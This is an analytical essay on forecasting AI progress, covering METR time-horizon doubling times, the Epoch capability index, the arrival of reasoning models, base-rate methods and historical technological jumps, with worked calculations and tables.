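In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and retested 14 models. The overall doubling time stayed at 196 days, which it had already reached with the models of late 2025, but the recent trend became steeper.

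| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure for the revised tasks still uses the old estimates for the three earliest models. Growth rates in the table range from less than fourfold to about seventeenfold per year, so a forecast depends heavily on the starting date the forecaster picks.

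Part of the change came from the tasks. METR reports that its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks are probably slightly harder or easier than the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

The latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The 27-hour horizon on METR's new, harder tasks comes from the same work.

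### One hour in March 2025

These figures allow a simple test of the method. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after n months it is:

h = h₀ · 2^(n/d)

In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. November 2026 was 20 months later.

| Doubling time | 7 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted horizon in November 2026 | 7 hours | 32 hours | 47 hours |

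The measured 27 hours is nearly four times what the original seven-month trend predicted. On that trend, models would have reached 27 hours around December 2027, 13 months later than they did. The ends of the published interval, doubling times of 166 and 240 days, give about 13 and 6 hours. Both are far too low because the interval allowed for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for a change in the doubling time itself.

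Kwa and colleagues had already noted that o3 lay well above the long-run line and that progress might have sped up. Their fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, which would have predicted a time horizon of about 19 hours.

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as support for one calculation over another. Taken at face value, the figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The 3.6-month trend overshoots when it starts from one hour, partly because a fitted line need not pass through any particular model's result. But no plausible correction for the change in tasks brings 27 hours down to seven, particularly as the new tasks are harder.

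People close to the measurements made better forecasts for 2026. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the measured horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. If 27 hours remains the best result, both estimates will look sensible.

The change of pace also affects longer forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended the original trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 167 hours in September 2027. Even if the doubling time returns to seven months, the date is June 2028.

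### Capability indices

An index avoids the need to time people. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula is similar to METR's:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The scale is arbitrary, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero.

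Suppose a benchmark has an α of 2 and the best model's capability rises by 0.55 a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability minus difficulty | −1.10 | −0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| Score | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

Capability rises steadily, but the score's yearly gains grow and then shrink. A forecaster who extended the gain between the first two years would predict 55% for year 4, which is 20 points too low. One who extended the next year's gain would predict 100% for year 5.

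The 0.55 is the rate that Ho and colleagues measured for leading models, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. It is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found a formula for converting capability into METR's time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among those with enough data.

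We can now roughly test the trend that Ho and colleagues described in October 2025. GPT-5 had a capability score of 2.65, which converts to a time horizon of about three hours. Growth of 0.55 a year from October 2025 would bring the horizon to 27 hours by November 2026, exactly METR's figure. The exact match is partly luck, because counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 instead gives 38 hours, the interval for the growth rate allows a wide range of forecasts, and METR's new tasks are not the ones behind the conversion formula. Still, the index forecast came much closer than the seven-month trend, mainly because it started later and relied more on recent models.

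The Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the quantities Cotra forecast for 2026, applies the same method to newer data and rescales the numbers. In January its trend was 15.5 points a year. In November, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported Epoch AI's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Extending the January trend would have given about the right pace. Either of the newer rates would put the top score at the end of December within two points of Cotra's forecast.

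### A step or a steeper slope

An index can also reveal a trend break, though not easily. METR studied Anthropic's own version, with access to results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

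The same data points fit more than one explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos, a larger model, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. If that reading is right, progress has still accelerated, but a forecaster who assumed a factor of 1.9 would be mistaking part of a one-time jump for a lasting increase in pace.

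The choice of scale affects how big an advance a model appears to be. In May 2026, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos caused alarm on social media. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same model was not far off the trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's headline figure describes software tasks. In July 2025, METR applied the same method to other domains and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, though their lengths differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might have a horizon of a day in one field and minutes in another. A forecast of when AI will complete "day-long tasks" is therefore of little use unless it names the field.

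Doubling times differ too, even within software. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days they found on their own tasks for models of the same period. They suspect the difference comes from the estimates of how long each task takes a human. For SWE-bench, annotators estimated how long a fix would take someone who knew the code, and they may have underestimated the easier fixes by more than the harder ones. That would make early models' horizons too low and growth look too fast.

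*Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across domains, although several domains had too few benchmarks for the differences to mean much. All are far longer than METR's recent doubling times. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests much of the recent growth depends on models working through problems in writing.

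An index summarizes a model's overall capability in a single number, so two models with equal scores can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on software than their overall capability implied and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as novelty and surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. None of these tasks was as messy as ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that extrapolated 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, are 33 times longer than those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those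 seen inside Google.

### Too few long tasks

Opus 4.5's horizon is hard to measure because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Near the 50% mark, each doubling of task length lowers the rate by only ten percentage points. If a tester's sample happened to be slightly easy, and the model passed 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, the estimated horizon would double from five hours to ten.

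More long tasks would reduce this error, but METR had few. The upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours with the original tasks and still above 12 with the revised ones. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted even the revised tasks. METR first estimated that model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The shortage of hard tasks explains the interval of 5 to 66 hours, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes. When a model passes most of the longest tasks available, its failures no longer show where its limit lies, so the data can exclude a low horizon much better than a high one.

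In May, METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Marcus objects that the tasks were inadequate only for measuring 50% success and could still measure further gains at 80%. He is right, and this gives forecasters a reason to follow the 80% line as well, although it doesn't help them assess performance on week-long projects.

Kwa and colleagues offer a better defence of the trend. They trust its slope more than any single point, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's measured horizon together, so errors in the individual figures largely cancel in comparisons between models. Changing the tasks weakens this defence, since the errors before and after the change may differ.

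Training is another source of error. METR keeps tasks private where it can, but it has publicly described many of them. A company could train its models on similar problems, which would make the horizon rise faster than the models' ability at software work in general. An outsider could not detect this from the chart alone.

### Whose hours?

Every horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, and these times are less reliable than the curve suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because it had no valid timings for them. Timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, where they matter most, and people had completed timed attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also considers METR's sample of people very small and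 biased.

The method also ignores failed human attempts. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and a task that half of professionals fail is probably harder than the times of the successful attempts imply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

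Because the trend line is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole line without changing its slope. Every predicted date then moves about 1.2 doublings earlier, or a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this can't be checked with the public data.

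A larger issue is that the people METR timed were new to the code. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. If those ratios held generally, a 27-hour task would take an experienced colleague about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. METR accepts the point and recommends reading its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. That is a fair description of what METR measured, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know when AI will replace people who have worked on the same program for years.

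A tenfold increase in human time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and predicted held-out results better. For AI, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in those years. It cannot explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, because all of that rise came after models had passed 30 minutes.

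### Reliability beyond 50%

Many jobs need a success rate far above 50%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at similar rates, it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

That expectation may be right over many years, but individual models depart from it. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven, and its 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as those of older models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Moss in which accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

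The fitted curve is even less useful for estimating the 99% horizon. For Opus 4.5, it implies about seven seconds. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve, in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. With the same 50% horizon, Ord's curve implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, though neither figure is a measurement.

Later fits persuaded Ord that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the first day of a very long project would be more likely to get through the second. Zhao proves that the horizon curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose some tasks carry a high constant risk and others a low one. Agents soon fail the high-risk tasks, so successes on long tasks come mostly from the low-risk ones, and the average risk appears to fall although it is constant within every task.

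In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. If the outcomes had been independent luck, about 60% would have been. So a rising horizon largely reflects an increase in the number of tasks that a model can nearly always do. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in the original release are evidence against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. For the revised tasks, whether the risk appears to fall depends on how METR obtained the human times.

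### A straight line contains no cause

Time horizons that double steadily form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR found that this exponential trend fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in finite time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the pattern is a finding rather than a product of the method.

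Models improve because companies use more chips, more data and new training methods, so the trend line will stay straight only while the combined effect of those efforts stays steady. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If the two contributions add up, halving the growth of computing power would cut the overall pace to 73% of its previous rate and lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 4.9 months. A forecaster could not have predicted that slowdown from the earlier points on the chart.

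Past data also provide little evidence about a ceiling. Suppose horizons followed an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000 hours. At 27 hours, that curve would be less than 3% below a pure exponential. This difference is far too small to detect when the uncertainty for a single model can span a factor of thirteen. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting such curves, which is that without signs of a slowdown, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

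Even a slowdown already under way could go unnoticed for months. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to 7 tomorrow, the best time horizon in six months would be lower than the trend predicts by a factor of 1.75. After a year the factor would be about three, and a forecaster could be fairly confident that the pace had changed, unless METR had replaced its tasks in the meantime.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, held for more than 50 years without anyone deriving it from first principles. It is a good precedent for taking trend lines seriously, but it also shows that their slope can change. Gordon Moore first expected the number to double every year, and in 1975 he revised that to every two years.

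Forecasters can at least work out what to watch by reasoning about causes. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base, and could not keep doing so once it made up a sizable share of their computing budgets. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year.

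## Can a new method be predicted?

A trend line may stay straight because new methods keep arriving, but the chart doesn't show what the next one will be. A forecaster can try to predict that a new method will come, which one, or when. Reasoning models, the clearest recent breakthrough in general reasoning, show how different those tasks are. Researchers had published most of the ingredients beforehand, yet the results surprised even specialists.

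### From a prompt to a training method

The idea began as a way of wording prompts. In January 2022 researchers at Google showed that an unmodified language model solves more problems if its prompt contains worked examples with every step written out. The model does better because each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one.

Two months later Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method for turning such steps into training data. The model tries many problems that have known answers, writing out its reasoning each time. The researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer, train the model further on them, and repeat with the improved model. The method requires a correct answer for each problem, but nobody has to write out the solutions.

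| Date | Step | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Step-by-step prompting | Method and results |
| March 2022 | Training on a model's own correct solutions (STaR) | Method and results |
| February 2024 | GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Method and results |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Results, a preview version and an outline of the method |
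| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Results |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Method, results and the model itself |

With GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. *o1* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley released a paper in August 2024 on a related idea, using more computing power while a model answers.

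OpenAI combined these ideas on a large scale in o1. The model applies step-by-step thinking both in training and in use, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, while the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. People comparing anonymous answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some tasks mainly about language.

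The method then spread quickly. DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview and scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, between o1-preview (135.8) and the full o1 (142.7). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model had gone through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

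### Who saw it coming

Many people in the field expected something like o1. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer* calls combining language models with the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. On the day of o1's release, Jason Rute wrote in the chat thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, 2024) that the approach closely resembled methods that already worked for formal theorem proving.

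Researchers' early hopes for a method that later worked are weaker evidence of foresight than they look, because laboratories pursue many promising ideas at once and people remember the ones that worked. Nobody can calculate how often such hopes come true without a list of candidates written down beforehand.

The timing was harder to foresee. In autumn 2024, several news reports claimed that larger models no longer brought proportional gains. One journalist reviewed those reports about a month before o3 and expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than in the previous dozen years. The same journalist later wrote *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*.

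Forecasts also underestimated the size of the improvement. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of its problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a feeling at the launch that machines would not get past 5% for years. According to *Punctuated equilibria*, Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, thought that answering even one question correctly would be well beyond the AI of the time. Another Fields medallist, Terence Tao, expected that AI would not solve the hardest problems for at least several years.

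About six weeks after the benchmark's release, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of its problems. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, wrote that his team had not expected such results so soon. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, had expected them to take more than a year. o3 was also tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The puzzles' creator, François Chollet, called o3's score a surprising step change in a note that Willison (2024) quotes.

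These people already knew about the method. OpenAI had announced o1 two months before FrontierMath appeared, along with charts in which accuracy was still climbing as computing power increased. Knowing that a method exists is evidently not enough to predict what it will achieve with much more computing power on a new kind of problem.

The 25% score also meant less than it first seemed to. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports no known case of o3-mini, a later model, solving a recent Olympiad problem, even though it scored well on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave lower scores than OpenAI's, and Bengio and colleagues put the best result at about 10% in early 2025 and about 25% only by October. On those figures, the rise from 2% took most of a year instead of six weeks. That is still much faster than the mathematicians expected, and by the summer of 2026 Claude Fable had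 reached about 90%.

On the day OpenAI released o1, Noam Brown, a researcher there, wrote that the company wanted future versions to think for hours, days or even weeks, and asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof came 26 months later, with a rival company's model. Brown gave neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can score his remark as a forecast, but it was right about the direction of progress.

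### Did the slope change in 2024?

If reasoning models broke the trend in AI progress, the slope on a chart of that progress should change when they arrive. Researchers test this by fitting one straight line to the data, then two lines with different slopes, and checking whether the two lines fit better by more than their extra flexibility would explain.

Several analyses found that AI capabilities began to grow faster. On the index that Ho and colleagues built, capability grew by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.95, just below the doubling they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar change in the current version of the index, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has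 sped up* also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024.

A break in April 2024 is hard to attribute to reasoning models, because o1-preview didn't appear until September. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports the same problem in METR's data. Repeating the analysis thousands of times, each time with a random fifth of the models removed, gave a median break date in late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fell before mid-May. Several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster line.

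There are at least two possible explanations for this. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released models that reason at length. A commenter on the post suspects this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, because it was unusually good at software. Alternatively, the break date may be a poor guide to the cause, because if a new group of models starts higher and also improves faster, a single trend line may fit best when it bends before the first of them.

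Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that second idea by comparing eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to early models only, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. On three measures (the capability index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

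This is the best evidence that reasoning models were a trend break, but other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The winning curve also requires sorting models into two groups, which no forecaster could have done before the first reasoning model existed.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The pace may have stayed steady because developers have not focused their training on such conditions, though there was only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. We therefore have good evidence of a trend break in work that is easy to check, but almost no evidence either way for open-ended work.

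*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* is more sceptical. People choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, so a bend in both the index and the time horizons could come from a shared flaw in measurement. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. But the flaw would have to appear in 2024 and affect both scales but not WeirdML.

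A more recent speedup in progress may be unrelated to the original switch to reasoning models. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, meaning judgment about experiments. It tested for a change in trend at each model's release date and kept the date that most improved the fit. Progress on one of its two measures sped up in December 2025, with the release of GPT-5.2. The most likely change on the other measure fell on the same date but was not statistically significant.

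### A straight line made of S-curves

A new method can be both a trend break and a continuation of the trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) treat a model's time horizon as the product of a base ability, which comes from pre-training, and the boost from reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve. They prove that a product of such curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then flattens.

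On this view, anyone who extends METR's straight line is implicitly predicting that new methods will keep replacing exhausted ones, without predicting what those methods will be.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint had passed in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the best horizons then were about two hours, so that curve levels off at around four hours. METR had measured nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 before their paper appeared, and it measured 27 hours a year later. The S-curve had fitted the earlier data much better than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues judged the fit in raw time instead of logarithms, so a few recent models dominated the comparison.

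They did not present the curve as a rigorous forecast, and its failure does not refute their more general argument. The version with two S-curves puts the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. It would be hard to disprove, because a defender could attribute any later growth to another breakthrough.

### Base rates

When no trend shows when the next method will come, a forecaster can start from how often such things have happened. If the event has never happened, a common starting point is Laplace's rule. It treats every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely at the outset and then updates on the record. After n years without a success, the chance of one next year is:

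1/(n + 2)

After 12 years without a success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/14 chance, or about 7%, of one in the next year. After n such years, the chance of at least one success in the next k years is k/(n + k + 1), so for two years it is 2/15, or about 13%.

The rule's answer depends on when the count starts, which the rule does not specify. Suppose a forecaster had applied it to the Riemann hypothesis at the beginning of 2026. Counting the 166 full years since it was posed in 1859 gives a 0.6% chance of a proof in 2026. A forecaster who thought only the years since GPT-4 were relevant would have counted three failures and arrived at 20%. Counting only 2025, the first full year with reasoning models, gives 33%.

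For events that have happened before, the simplest tool is a constant-rate model. If r breakthroughs occurred in T years, the model assumes that they continue at r/T a year on average, with no year more likely than another. The chance of at least one in the next t years is:

1 − e^(−r·t/T)

We can use the 12 years from 2013 to 2024 to estimate the chance of a comparable breakthrough in the following two years. The lists below are only an illustration.

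| What counts | Number in 12 years | Chance of at least one in the next two |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models only | 1 | 15% |
| Also the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and GPT-3's demonstration of scale | 3 | 39% |
| Also AlphaGo, step-by-step prompting and training on human feedback | 6 | 63% |

All three lists are defensible, but the last gives a chance four times as high as the first. Counting the reasoning models o1, o3 and R1 separately would raise it further. The calculation is simple, and nearly all the judgment is in choosing what to list.

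Even with an agreed list, the estimate would be uncertain because three events are a tiny sample. A 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 events per 12 years, which puts the chance of at least one event in two years between 10% and 77%. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If growing research budgets or AI's own help with research had doubled the rate, the middle estimate would rise from 39% to 63%.

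A base rate of this kind is still a useful check on extreme claims, because it is hard to make a list of past breakthroughs that supports a 1% or a 99% chance of another within two years. But it estimates only the chance that some breakthrough of a certain size will occur. A forecaster in 2022 who had never heard of step-by-step prompting would have reached the same estimate.

### Jumps in older technologies

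Other technologies have longer records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. A jump was large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was also clear enough to make the departure obvious.

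Ten events produced large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of short messages. Some famous inventions produced no jump of even ten years in the trends studied. Penicillin, for example, produced none in deaths from syphilis. Neither AI trend had a ten-year jump. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 program that began the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead in image recognition, though the earlier data covered just two years.

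*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it examined, but in only about 0.1% of years per trend. These jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. The figures are more like upper limits than averages, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The 0.1% is far below the 15 to 63% in the table above, mainly because a jump had to bring a century's progress at once on one particular measure, which is a much stricter test than a breakthrough somewhere in a field.

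The size of a jump depends on the measure. ARC-AGI-1 scores took four years to go from 0% to 5%, or 1.25 points a year, and then o3 scored 75.7%. By AI Impacts' method, that jump equals about 56 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the full version of o1, released in December 2024, was only 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning model on Epoch AI's capability index. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year, so this was about 15 months of progress. The choice of trend also matters. The steamship Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier ships better.

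Grace also found that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Knowing this pattern would have helped forecasters in December 2024, when they had to decide whether o3 was a one-off gain. The capability index has kept rising at its faster rate since then.

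Some jumps were foreseeable. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft long before they could cross an ocean, and a ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to go that far. Someone following both trends could have predicted that the record speed for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap as soon as rockets had the range. AI forecasters could similarly track a promising method while it is still worse than the leading one. The work on reasoning published before o1 made that possible in principle, although few people seem to have used it to make a dated forecast.

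### A test on electronic components

A jump is easy to explain afterwards, so a fairer test is to predict it using only earlier data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) reports such a test on about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. Punctuated equilibrium is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change.

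For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, the study tracked the level that the top 1% of products reached each year. It defined an advance as a rise of at least 26% over the previous best. In 29 capabilities studied closely, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

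They then tried to predict which of 204 capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. A simple model used four facts about a capability's history, including its recent growth and the time since its last advance. A fuller model added 20 facts about the market, such as the number of products, competition between manufacturers and how ordinary products were changing. For each test year, they fitted both models only to data from earlier years.

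The extra data made the forecasts worse. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen capability that advanced than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The fuller model scored 0.042 lower than the simple model on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. In 2009 it scored 0.283, against 0.539 for the simple model, though only four capabilities advanced that year. The fuller model's probabilities were also too high. Capabilities that it gave a 30 to 40% chance of advancing did so only 10% of the time.

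M'Hamdi and Jeong point out that catalogues leave out much of what drives development, such as prices, sales and how badly customers want an improvement. Overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in past data that don't last, probably caused the poor predictions. Advances were rare, with only 270 in the whole dataset, and the earliest fits used as few as 55 examples to estimate the effects of up to 24 variables. A forecaster who studies the history of AI breakthroughs has far fewer cases and just as many possible explanations.

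Even the simple model was hardly useful. Advances occurred in 11% of the test cases, and giving every case an 11% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.0975, slightly better than the model's 0.098, though nobody could have known the exact rate in advance. The time since the last advance did not reliably predict the next one, which is consistent with a constant-rate model. Forecasters in this industry could therefore estimate roughly how many capabilities would jump in a typical year, but not which ones. These results are for electronic components and may not apply to AI models, and a specialist who knew what was happening in the laboratories might have made better predictions than those based on a catalogue.

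### Can AI models forecast scientific advances?

AI models have read more research than any specialist, so they might be better at predicting the next method. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CUSP, a collection of 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The advances come from eight fields, and about a quarter of them are in AI research.

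CUSP has separate questions about whether an advance will happen, which method will achieve it, and when it will happen. It also includes a task to write a full research plan. The table shows results for advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

| Question | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? (yes or no) | No model above 52.6% | Always answering "no" scores 57% |
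| Which of four methods will work? | 43% to 79% | Guessing scores 25% |
| When? | Median answer 4 to 26 months too late | |
| Propose a method | Best model 5.0 out of 10 | |

GPT-5.4 had the best result on methods. But the question assumes that the advance will happen and includes the right method among the four options, so answering it is much easier than finding the method unaided. When the models had to write their own plans, the plans were often feasible but rarely resembled what the scientists had done. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for resemblance, 3.3 out of 10.

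The yes-or-no results are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues created false cases by altering details of real findings. For example, one question asked whether a type of drug would be shown to strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice, and its altered version asked whether the drug would be shown not to. Such questions test whether a model can predict the result of a particular experiment, not whether it can predict that a field is about to advance. The models also scored close to 50% on advances from before their training data ended, which they could have read about, so poor forecasting alone cannot explain those scores.

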